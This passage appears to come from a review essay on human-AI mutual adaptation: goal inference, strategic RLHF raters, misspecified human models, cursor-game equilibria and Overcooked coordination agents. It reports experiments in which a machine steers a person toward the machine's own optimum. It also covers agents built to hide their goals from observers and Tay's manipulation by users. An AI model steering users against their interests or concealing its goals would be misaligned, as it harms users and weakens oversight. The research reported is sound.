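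A more accurate model of teachers does not always help the robot infer their goals. A mixture of the naive and pedagogic models predicted people's paths far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot guessed no better when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can be better than another at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals. In their example, the first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does, but gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. (The paper prints a lower figure for the second model, apparently because an exponent is wrong.) The second model does better on goals because the robot's prior treats two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, and the model's errors about behaviour happen to cancel the error in the prior.

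The robots in this test only processed recorded paths, so nobody could see a robot misunderstand and try something else.

### How many users have to be teaching?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the user more control because it responds more strongly to what the user does. In their block-building example, only the pragmatic robot will build shape A when its prior is below one third. They say pragmatic robots are more responsive "regardless of modeling accuracy".

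Their evidence does not support so broad a claim. Their calculations assume a user who behaves as the pragmatic robot expects, apart from some noise, and do not cover how often that robot fails a naive user. Their theorem applies only to games that meet its two conditions. A robot that responds strongly to the user's actions also responds strongly to accidental ones.

An invented example shows how the two considerations trade off. The user wants goal A with probability 0.3 and goal B with probability 0.7. Users who want A always take a particular action that signals A. Among users who want B, naive users take that action 50% of the time and pedagogic users take it 5% of the time.

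| | Naive user | Pedagogic user |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 30% | 30% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 35% | 3.5% |

*Illustration: how often each assistant picks the wrong goal.*

After the signal, the literal assistant's belief in A is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46. It therefore picks B whatever the user does, and fails the 30% of users who want A. The pragmatic assistant's belief in A is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.035), or 0.90, so it picks A and fails only the users who want B but still give the signal. These are 35% of naive users (0.7 × 0.5) and 3.5% of pedagogic ones (0.7 × 0.05). If a share p of users are pedagogic, the pragmatic assistant errs in 35 − 31.5p per cent of cases, which is lower than the literal assistant's 30% once p is above about 16%.

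These numbers are consistent with Milli and Dragan's theoretical ranking, but the pragmatic assistant does better in most populations. The ranking compares pairings of user and assistant, whereas a designer can choose only the assistant. The designer needs to know whether the 26.5 points gained with each pedagogic user outweigh the 5 points lost with each naive one, and the ranking does not give the size of either. The table cannot reproduce the result with real teachers because it assumes that pedagogic users behave exactly as the pragmatic assistant expects.

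The 16% threshold also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the prior for A is 0.2, the pragmatic assistant needs 56% of users to be pedagogic, and if it is 0.1, it needs 86%. Above a prior of one third, the two assistants make the same choices. The table also treats all errors as equally bad. If giving A to someone who wants B is twice as bad as the reverse, the threshold rises to 63%. Finally, the assistant sees only one action. If it could wait for a second, independent one, both assistants would pick A after two signals and B otherwise, so it would no longer matter which assistant was used.

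The errors also affect different users. Users who want A cannot make the literal assistant pick it. Users who want B but give the signal by accident can take the other action next time, if they work out what went wrong. This difference is the best argument for Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's position, but testing it requires an experiment in which people get a second try.

### Users who hide what they want

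Every user discussed so far has wanted the assistant to identify the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this an assumption of the assistance game, and recent theory, such as that of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, still assumes that the user and the assistant share an objective.

The assumption fails, for example, when people want privacy. Suppose somebody wants A but would rather the assistant didn't know, so they avoid the signal. Both assistants in the table assume that people who want A always give the signal, so they become certain that this person wants B. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so nothing the person does later will correct the mistake.

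The reward in the assistance game does not depend on what the assistant knows, but a designer could add a penalty for knowing too much. The assistant would then have a reason to avoid learning some things. However, the company that runs it might still want the data, and the user would have to guess whose interests the assistant serves.

Research on hiding goals has mostly studied artificial agents. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Liu, Yang and colleagues built agents that hide their reward function by acting ambiguously. People who watched these agents identified the true reward function less reliably than they did for an honest agent. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), which studies observers who use inverse reinforcement learning, reports that one of its methods for hiding rewards earned widely varying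 rewards because privacy and reward are hard to balance. Among human users, according to *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (2023), privacy worries lead people to switch off an assistant's functions or find workarounds. The paper proposes inferring a user's privacy preferences from those of similar users. This would spare people many questions, but the system would need to know which users are similar.

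### Several people, one system

The shared goal also disappears when several people use one system and want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so each may gain by misleading the robot.

Suppose three housemates like the living room at 18, 19 and 23 degrees, and a thermostat learns from one demonstration by each and sets the average. If all three are honest, it sets 20. But the third housemate can demonstrate 32 degrees, which brings the average to 23. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common family of learning methods, which match the average features of the demonstrations, is open to this kind of exaggeration, and that a computer can quickly find the most effective exaggeration. The philosopher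 Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences at all, the only methods that never reward dishonesty are those that choose between two outcomes, those that let one person choose, and random mixtures of these.

Fickinger and colleagues propose giving demonstrations direct consequences for the people who make them. The third housemate will hesitate to demonstrate 32 degrees if it means sitting in that heat all evening. The researchers prove that honesty is always best if people care enough about the direct results of their demonstration compared with what the robot does afterwards. Weaker consequences also reduce the incentive to lie. When three people vote on three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth if the voter cares as much about the vote they cast as about the result.

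This protection is missing when users lose nothing by lying. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' tweets. Pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than a day and lost nothing by doing so.

### Raters who exaggerate

People who compare chatbot answers for RLHF are in much the same position as Tay's users, because they lose nothing by choosing the answer they like less. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if such raters try to pull the finished model towards their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences.

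In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, two raters judge two possible answers. The first answer is worth ½ to each rater, and the second is worth ¾ to the first rater and nothing to the other. If both raters are honest, a method that maximises total reward picks the first answer, for a total of 1. The first rater likes one feature of the answers and doesn't care about a second feature, which only the first answer has. If the first rater labels as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to them. The method then picks the second answer, and the total falls to ¾. They also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about something that matters to nobody.

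A strategyproof method, which gives raters no incentive to misreport their preferences, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case when there are k raters. The proof uses a result similar to the one that limits Fickinger's robot. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, who may disagree with all the others, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be worthless.

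Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate guarantee. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the answers. The median of the housemates' temperatures is 19, and it stays at 19 however hot a room the third one demonstrates. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates. The amount a rater can still gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also be varied enough to reveal what the rater thinks of every policy that a lie could produce.

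The guarantee assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Adding raters reduces one part of the method's loss, because the median gets closer to the average, but increases the other part. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that second part from growing. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, so it gives no extra weight to a housemate who becomes ill at 19 degrees.

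In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study exact guarantees and set aside the problem of estimating preferences. One of their methods picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. People gain nothing by lying about their preferences, because a person's report matters only when they are picked, and then they want the answer they actually prefer. A single model can have the same effect on average by giving each answer as often as the random pick would.

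This method can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost only a limited part of the benefit on four sets of real preferences (about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers), because those preferences did not have that pattern.

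Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everybody's labels, approaches a strategyproof method as raters become perfectly consistent, provided that the training questions resemble those users ask. The seemingly contradictory finding by Kleine Buening and colleagues concerns methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately, then search for the policy that maximises either the raters' total satisfaction or that of the least satisfied rater. The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues applies to a model whose answers follow the proportions of the raters' votes, so a developer who goes on to train the model to give only the highest-scoring answer can no longer rely on it.

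*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes other proposals, which would pay raters in ways that make honesty worthwhile, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that raters act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. These papers show that raters would have a reason to lie, but not how many do.

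Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled opinion to report and make one up on the spot. This problem is more ordinary than strategic answering and may be larger. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who mistook such answers for strategy would again be misjudging why people act.

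### How far does a small error spread?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads the assistant to infer a slightly wrong goal or a badly wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, there is always some pattern of behaviour that is almost identical to the model's predictions but causes a very large error in the inferred reward. They construct this pattern by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant happens to observe, and such a match is unlikely to arise by chance.

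They also prove that, under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Roughly, the condition requires that as a person comes to value something more, an action that has become less attractive to them cannot become attractive again. A strategic user can easily violate this. For example, a listener might skip songs they dislike, play songs they quite like, and skip guilty pleasures they love because they fear being given too many similar songs.

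Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a human model affects what can be inferred from a person's behaviour. They used grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten people who played Lunar Lander misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then inferred the pad's location from the policy's behaviour, using human models that ranged from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The more closely the model matched the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred location.

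Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and can be as high as 1. By this measure, the Boltzmann model cannot guarantee a small error in the reward even if the person's behaviour differs from the model by only a tiny amount. One reason is that a person with a very faint preference for A acts almost exactly like one with a very faint preference for B. Confusing the two does the user little harm, but the measured error is as large as it would be for strong preferences, because the measure ignores their strength.

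Skalse and Abate's results on single parameters are more worrying. If the model is even slightly wrong about how much the person values later rewards compared with immediate ones, or about how actions change the world, the resulting error can reach 0.5, which they call very large. An error in β does not harm the inferred ranking, provided that the rest of the Boltzmann model is right and the assistant has seen enough behaviour. Mistaking a strategic user for a naive one is partly an error about how much the user values later rewards, because the strategic user counts later rewards that the model leaves out.

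The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and consider the worst case, while the assistant in Hong and colleagues' experiments had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the range of possible rewards might avoid some of their results, as long as the range still includes the true reward. Misjudging why the user is acting is therefore much less risky for an assistant that chooses between four recipes than for one that tries to learn everything a person values.

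Simulations also suggest that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality hurts inference far more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an assistant that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further off, and the Boltzmann assistant concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

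An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product with flashy packaging because they couldn't judge the cheaper one well, and a robot that doesn't realise this infers that they value packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst, under their true goal, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want. Other errors about the options do much less harm, so the paper suggests that designers who can't model the options correctly should at least err in the less harmful direction.

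## Where do a person and a machine end up when each keeps adapting to the other?

A robot that misreads one action can watch the next, and its user may try something different after seeing the robot's response. The earlier example of the two music services was also about where such a process stops, but only the service learned, while listeners followed a fixed rule. When both parties learn and want different things, the process could stop at any of several points described by game theory.

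At a Nash equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only their own action. A Stackelberg equilibrium has a leader and a follower. The follower makes the best reply to whatever the leader does, and the leader anticipates this and picks the action that will work out best for them given that reply. For example, someone whose companion always walks beside them can get both of them into the shade by crossing the road. A pedagogic user is a leader in this sense, because they choose each action with the literal assistant's reply in mind.

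Some evidence suggests that people reach Nash equilibria through movement alone. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, in which each player tried to gain control with little effort. The pairs mostly settled on Nash solutions, while people who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

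### Shrinking a bar

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden replaced one of the players with an algorithm. They ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Participants moved a cursor left and right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position, h, ran from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. The bar's height depended on h and on a second number, m, which a machine chose and participants could not see.

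The person and the machine each had a cost to minimise:

person: c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine: c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

The bar showed the square root of the person's cost, which makes small differences easier to see without moving the lowest point. Neither party controls both h and m. The person does best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the bar disappears, while the machine does best when both are 0.

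The person's cost changes with h at a rate of h − m/3 + 2/15, so it is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. If the machine holds m at −0.2, that gives h = −0.2. The machine's cost changes with m at a rate of m − h, so it is lowest when m = h, which is already true here. Neither can lower its own cost by moving alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium, and the person's cost there is 0.144.

Now suppose the machine copies the person wherever they go. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2, where it equals 0.08. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. The person doesn't have to know that anything is following them. When they move slightly to the right from −0.2, the bar would barely change if the machine stayed still, but it visibly shrinks when the machine copies the move, so they keep going. The machine's cost is 0.02 at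 both equilibria, so the person's gain doesn't make the machine worse off.

The first experiment varied how fast the machine copied. The machine moved m some fraction of the way towards h sixty times a second. At a fraction of 0.003, it took almost four seconds to close half the gap, and at 0.3, about two updates. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds, and the software mirrored the cursor's movement at random so that they could not memorise the answer. People settled near −0.2 when the machine stood still and near 0.2 when it copied instantly, and they shifted from one to the other over the speeds in between.

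At the slowest speed, the researchers fixed the machine at its Nash value, so people were finding the best reply to something that didn't adapt. The same is true of the instant copier, which follows one unchanging rule. Only the intermediate speeds involve two parties adjusting at once. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if people had followed the slope of their own cost with m held constant, changing the machine's speed would not have moved the resting point. People seem to judge a move by the bar they see after the machine has replied. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* that the way the screen displays the cost also affects which of the two equilibria people end up near.

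An assistant that assumed the cursor came to rest where the person wanted it would infer −0.2 at one speed and 0.2 at another. The person's cost function is the same at both speeds, and its optimum is 0.1.

### A machine that models the person

In another experiment, the machine tried to estimate how a person reacts to it. It set its position m from the person's position h by the rule m = Lh, starting with L = 1, which copied the person. It played trials in pairs, adding a small constant to m in one of the two. It then divided the change in the person's position by the change in its own to estimate the person's reaction, and chose the L that would be best for it if that estimate were right. It repeated this procedure with each new L, for ten rounds in all.

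In theory, this process raises L from 1 to about 1.35. Participants and machines ended up with slopes statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones, although their positions fell a little short. At the predicted end point, the person's cost is 0.060, the lowest so far, and the machine's is 0.043, so the machine roughly doubles its own cost by trying to reduce it.

The error comes from treating the person's measured reaction as a fixed trait. When the machine holds m constant within each trial and varies it between trials, the person's best position rises by 1/3 for every unit that m rises. When the machine copies the person and adds a small constant, the person's best position falls by 0.2 for every unit that m rises. The person and their cost function are the same in both cases, but the reaction has the opposite sign because the machine's rule has changed. Each estimate was roughly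 right for the rule in use when it was measured, but it was out of date once the machine adopted a new rule.

### Steering someone who makes no mistakes

The last algorithm in the paper skips the estimate. The machine again sets m = Lh and plays trials in pairs, but this time L differs slightly between the two. The machine compares its own median cost in each and moves L in the direction that lowered it. It has to see the cursor to calculate Lh, but it never works out what the person wants.

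For example, at L = 1 the person's best position is 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. At L = 1.1 the person's best position is about 0.228 and the machine's cost is 0.026. The machine therefore lowers L. In general, the person's best position is

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

which is zero when L = 5/11, or about 0.45. At that slope, a small move to the right from 0 raises the person's cost directly, at a rate of 2/15, and lowers it by the same amount through the machine's reply, since (22/75) × (5/11) = 2/15. The person finds that the bar is smallest at 0 and stays there. Since the machine's line passes through its own optimum, m is then 0 as well.

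| What the machine does | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 (Nash) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person (Stackelberg, person leads) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Models the person's reaction | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tunes its slope by its own cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Stays at 0.7 (person's optimum) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

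*Predicted outcomes, calculated from the two cost functions. The experiments did not include the last row.*

Participants began near 0.2 and ended close to 0 after ten rounds of tuning. Chasnov and colleagues report that the machine's final cost was not significantly above its minimum, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the p-value was 0.07 and the slope was still significantly different from 5/11. The paper's t-values for this experiment are also about three times its effect sizes, which fits a sample of ten rather than the stated 20. With 20 people, the remaining distance from 0 would have been significant. Still, people had moved about two and a half standard deviations away from where a copying machine would have left them. The algorithm also worked when the machine started from L = 0, when its optimum was at other points near 0, and when the cost functions had a quite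 different form.

Game theorists call this outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader commits to a rule for replying rather than to a single action. The person chose the best position available at each stage, yet the machine reached the outcome it was designed to seek, because its rule determined how each cursor movement would change the bar. Responding well to the bar therefore doesn't protect the person. To resist, the person would have to think about how the machine learns, and perhaps accept a larger bar for a few trials so that the lower slope would appear to give the machine a worse result. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on without end, but they saw no sign of this in practice.

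With steering, the person's cost was 0.016 higher than with a copying machine, but 0.048 lower than at the Nash equilibrium, where the machine would also have been worse off. This result depends on where the machine's optimum lies. By the same equations, a machine whose optimum was −0.4 for both numbers could use a line through that point with a slope of about −0.38. The person's best position would then be −0.4, at a cost of 0.224, well above the Nash cost.

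A machine designed to help would only have to hold m at 0.7, since the person would then move to 0.1 unprompted and the bar would vanish. But 0.7 is hard to find. Chasnov and colleagues suggest giving the machine a cost that stands in for the user's, such as the energy someone burns while walking in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the legs. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) present an algorithm, which they tested on people, that aims for the user's optimum in a repeated game without first inferring their cost. They argue that inferring the cost can be hard, have no unique answer, and be sensitive to the data. Their approach avoids errors from a wrong model of the user, but it needs a task that repeats often enough for trial and error.

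These experiments differ greatly from using a household robot. Each party chose a single number, so nobody had to settle on one of several equally good plans, as players of the cooking game Overcooked must. The researchers told people what to want and displayed it as a bar, which left participants with nothing to discover about their own preferences and no reason to hide them. An experiment lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and everyone earned $2 however well they did. The instructions described a bar, and none of the participants' comments afterwards mentioned another player. Treiman's participants changed their behaviour just because they heard that an AI was learning from them, so someone who knew that the bar belonged to a machine with its own aims might well play differently, perhaps out of spite.

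### People who won't follow

The theory predicts a single best reply for everyone, because everyone had the same cost function. Users of a real robot also differ in how willing they are to change their behaviour. In 2016, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues built a model of these differences, which they call the bounded-memory adaptation model. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies it to tasks where a person and a robot share control.

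In the model, the person has a preferred way of doing the task, such as passing an obstacle on the left. They choose their next move using only the last k exchanges with the robot, because people rarely have the time or mental capacity to weigh the whole history. If the robot has been pulling to the right, they switch to its way with probability α and otherwise keep to their own. This probability is the person's adaptability, and it ranges from 0 (they never switch) to 1 (they always switch).

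The robot cannot see α, so it keeps a belief about it, much as an assistant keeps a belief about the user's goal. If it begins with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance that the person will follow its next suggestion is 1/2. After one refusal the chance is 1/3, and after two it is 1/4. Suppose that persuading the person is worth 2.5 points to the team and that each refusal costs 1 point. Suggesting the right-hand route again is then worth 0.17 points on average after one refusal, and −0.13 after two. A robot that looks one step ahead should therefore try twice and then go left. (The points are invented. A robot that plans further ahead would also count what it learns from each refusal.)

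*Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) gives another reason for a robot to yield to the user, who may lose trust in it and stop using it if it keeps resisting. The robot in the paper first assumes that the person is fully adaptable, so it suggests its own route and then has to learn from the person's resistance.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this approach with people in three settings: handling an object together, moving around each other, and sharing control of a robot. They compared it with a robot that helped with whatever the user preferred. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that teams performed significantly better when the robot also tried to change the person's mind, because many users adopted its strategy. Users of the robot that always complied kept following a worse strategy. Users gave the two robots comparable ratings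 for trust.

This only helps if the robot's strategy really is better. A person may refuse to go right because they are stubborn, or because they can see a wet floor that the robot can't, and α is low either way. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, isolate one possible reason for refusing, which is that people often start with a wrong idea of what the robot can do. In their model, the person acts on a reward function that changes as they see the robot succeed or fail, and partly adapts without copying the robot's policy. The robot can then choose to show what it can do, even when another action would be better in the short run. Repeating a suggestion would achieve less with a person like this.

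### Muscles and decoders

People adapt to a machine for much longer, and with more at stake, when it is attached to their body. A neural interface uses a decoder to turn signals from the brain or muscles into commands for a computer or an artificial limb. Many decoders now retrain during use because no two people's signals are alike, while the user learns which signals have which effect.

Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, modelled this mutual adaptation as a game between the user and the decoder. In the model, the user tries to hit a target with little effort, while the decoder adjusts to reduce the error without making its own settings too extreme. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*,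 reports that participants tensed their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target on a screen. An article from the telecoms company Orange, *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, adds that there were 14 participants and 64 electrodes, and that the decoder recalibrated every 20 seconds.

When the researchers made the decoder learn fast, people followed the target less well and changed how they used their muscles less than they did with a slow decoder. Madduri (2024) reports in the thesis behind the study, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, that the decoder's starting point made no difference to performance. The penalty on the decoder's settings changed how much effort users put in, but not how well they did. A designer could use that penalty to influence how hard people work their muscles, which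 might be useful in rehabilitation.

A fast machine helped people in the cursor experiment and hindered them here. The two results don't conflict, because "fast" means something different in each. The fast copier reached the rule m = h within a fraction of a second and stayed there, so the person had a stable problem to solve. The fast decoder made larger changes every 20 seconds to the meaning of each muscle contraction, so whatever the user had just learned went out of date. Users benefit when the rule stays the same long enough to learn. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (Li, 2026) also finds that how quickly users learn depends on how the decoder adapts.

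The finding that people changed their muscle use less is harder to interpret, because researchers estimate a user's strategy from recordings made while the decoder is also changing. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) shows that such estimates reflect both the user and the decoder and do not uniquely identify what the user has done. In the equations of the cursor game, for example, the same person's best position shifts by +1/3 per unit of m if the machine holds still and by −0.2 if it copies them. So the fast decoder may have slowed people's learning, or it may have made the same learning look different. The drop in performance is a more secure finding because it doesn't depend on such an estimate.

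In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot guides people's wrist movements and estimates each user's cost function while it helps them. Twenty people each did ten trials, alternating between one minute without help and two minutes with it. In a typical participant, the robot's estimate rose and then levelled off after about 20 seconds, at what the paper calls an "apparent Nash equilibrium". A steady estimate is good evidence that the person and the robot have stopped adjusting to each other, but it doesn't establish that the robot has found the person's true cost function, because a different robot might have settled just as steadily on a different estimate.

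## What do Overcooked experiments show about people and agents adapting to each other?

Researchers study how people and agents coordinate using a simplified version of Overcooked, a 2016 video game in which players cook together against the clock. Two cooks sharing a small kitchen have more to settle than the two parties in the cursor experiments, such as who fetches the onions, who watches the pot and which way to walk around the counter. Several arrangements may work equally well.

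In the research version of Overcooked, two cooks move around a grid of tiles. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. At each step, a cook can stand still, move one tile or use whatever is in front of them. Both cooks receive the same score, usually 20 points per soup, and they cannot talk to each other.

In one of the standard kitchens, the cooks share a narrow ring-shaped corridor. They stay out of each other's way if they follow the same convention, either both walking clockwise or both walking anticlockwise, but they meet head-on if they choose different directions.

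### From copies to varied partners

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used Overcooked to test agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Self-play works well in competitive games such as Go, because an agent that has prepared for a strong opponent can also beat a weak one. In a shared kitchen, an agent that has only played with copies of itself may always walk clockwise and have no practice with a cook who doesn't.

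The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a simple model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. Carroll and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern with real people. The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to the person's way of playing.

Carroll and colleagues presented this work at the NeurIPS conference. A reviewer noted that it was the first to use Overcooked and praised it for challenging the belief that self-play was enough. The game has since become the standard test of whether an agent can work with a stranger. It is simple to simulate, people can play it in a web browser, and cooks who misunderstand each other soon get in each other's way. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*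 that more than 700 papers use it for this purpose.

Many of these papers replace the copies with a varied set of training partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, researchers train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save versions of each from the early and middle stages of training to stand in for less skilled players. They then train a new agent to play well with all these partners, which requires no recordings of people.

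*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS, which also tries to recognise its partner's strategy during the game. A neural network learns from recorded games to predict what a cook will do next, and the researchers sort the recorded styles of play into clusters. The agent practises with simulated partners from each cluster. When it meets a new partner, it compares each cluster's predictions with what the partner does and gives more weight to the clusters whose predictions are accurate.

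The weights have to allow for partners who change strategy. As an invented example, suppose there are two strategies, and each of the partner's actions is four times as likely under the one they are following. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of about a million to one after ten actions. If the partner then switches, the new strategy becomes the more probable one only after eleven more actions. TALENTS removes a small part of the total weight after each action and divides it equally among all the strategies. If that part is 10%, the new strategy becomes the more probable one after two actions. When the researchers replaced a simulated partner halfway through a game, a version without this redistribution did not detect the change and scored less in the second half.

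The researchers recruited 119 people, who each played a four-minute game with TALENTS and with two other agents. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either of the others. Judging by the test statistics, about 86 people remained in this comparison after exclusions. TALENTS did worse than the simplest of the three agents when it played with simulated partners in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. The researchers suspect that it had rarely succeeded there in practice because too many of its partners were unskilled.

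Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with frozen copies of those agents as partners. The new agent also had to predict how the kitchen would look at the next step, which requires anticipating the partner's move. In one test, the nearest pot held one onion and another held two. With a well-trained partner, the new agent tended to drop its onion in the nearest pot, which works if the partner brings the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walked to the other pot, which needed only one more onion.

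In a trial with 73 people, each person played one short game with each of six agents. Zhang and colleagues report that their agent scored significantly more than the other five, although four of those had trained in the test kitchens and theirs had not. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating.

### Why varied partners are not enough

Self-play agents and agents trained with varied partners both lack practice with a partner who is adapting to them. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, state the usual assumption that the partner's policy is "fixed for the duration of an episode". A partner with a fixed policy can still react to the situation, for example by stepping aside when someone blocks the way. But the training partners learned by playing with copies of themselves, so they were never rewarded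 for working out that an unfamiliar cook prefers to go clockwise and then doing the same.

Agents trained this way can still do well with people. In a trial by Ahmad and colleagues, 24 people scored 30% to 75% more with the new agent than with an earlier one, depending on the kitchen. These percentages come from the paper's table of average scores; its text gives 22% to 47%. The trial compared total scores and did not measure how much the people changed their own play.

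An agent that adapts to its partner may fail with a partner who does the same. Suppose one cook starts on tomato salad and the other on lettuce salad, and each then switches to whatever the other was making. They are still making different salads, and if both keep following this rule, they will swap forever. If only one had switched, they would have agreed.

### Training with partners that adapt

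In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) designed a kitchen where this problem arises. A divider separates the two cooks, who can make any of three salads: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, or tomato and carrot. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so each cook has to chop one and put it on a shared plate. The cook on the right then delivers the salad. All three salads are worth the same. Each pair plays five episodes in a row, with 40 steps in each to deliver a salad.

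The training has three stages:

1. The researchers write three simple agents by hand, each of which only ever makes one salad.
2. They train adaptive partners to do well with all three of these agents. A partner doesn't know which one it is facing, so it learns to adjust to what it sees.
3. They freeze ten adaptive partners and train the final agent with them.

The adaptive partners stop learning before the third stage, but their actions depend on what has happened so far, so they still adjust to the final agent during play. The hierarchy is similar to the ladder from naive user to pragmatic assistant, except that each level anticipates what the other cook will do rather than what the user wants. It also restricts how partners can adapt, which is necessary because a 2022 theorem rules out learning to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner.

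Biswas and colleagues trained each of six kinds of agent once with only the hand-written agents, which they call its original training, and once with adaptive partners. They then tested all six kinds with new adaptive partners.

| Agent | How it keeps track of its partner | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Learns to identify which training partner it is facing | 56% | 83% |
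| Generalist | Remembers earlier episodes, with no separate model of the partner | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does, and forgets after each episode | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | Makes the same predictions but remembers earlier episodes | 35% | 92% |
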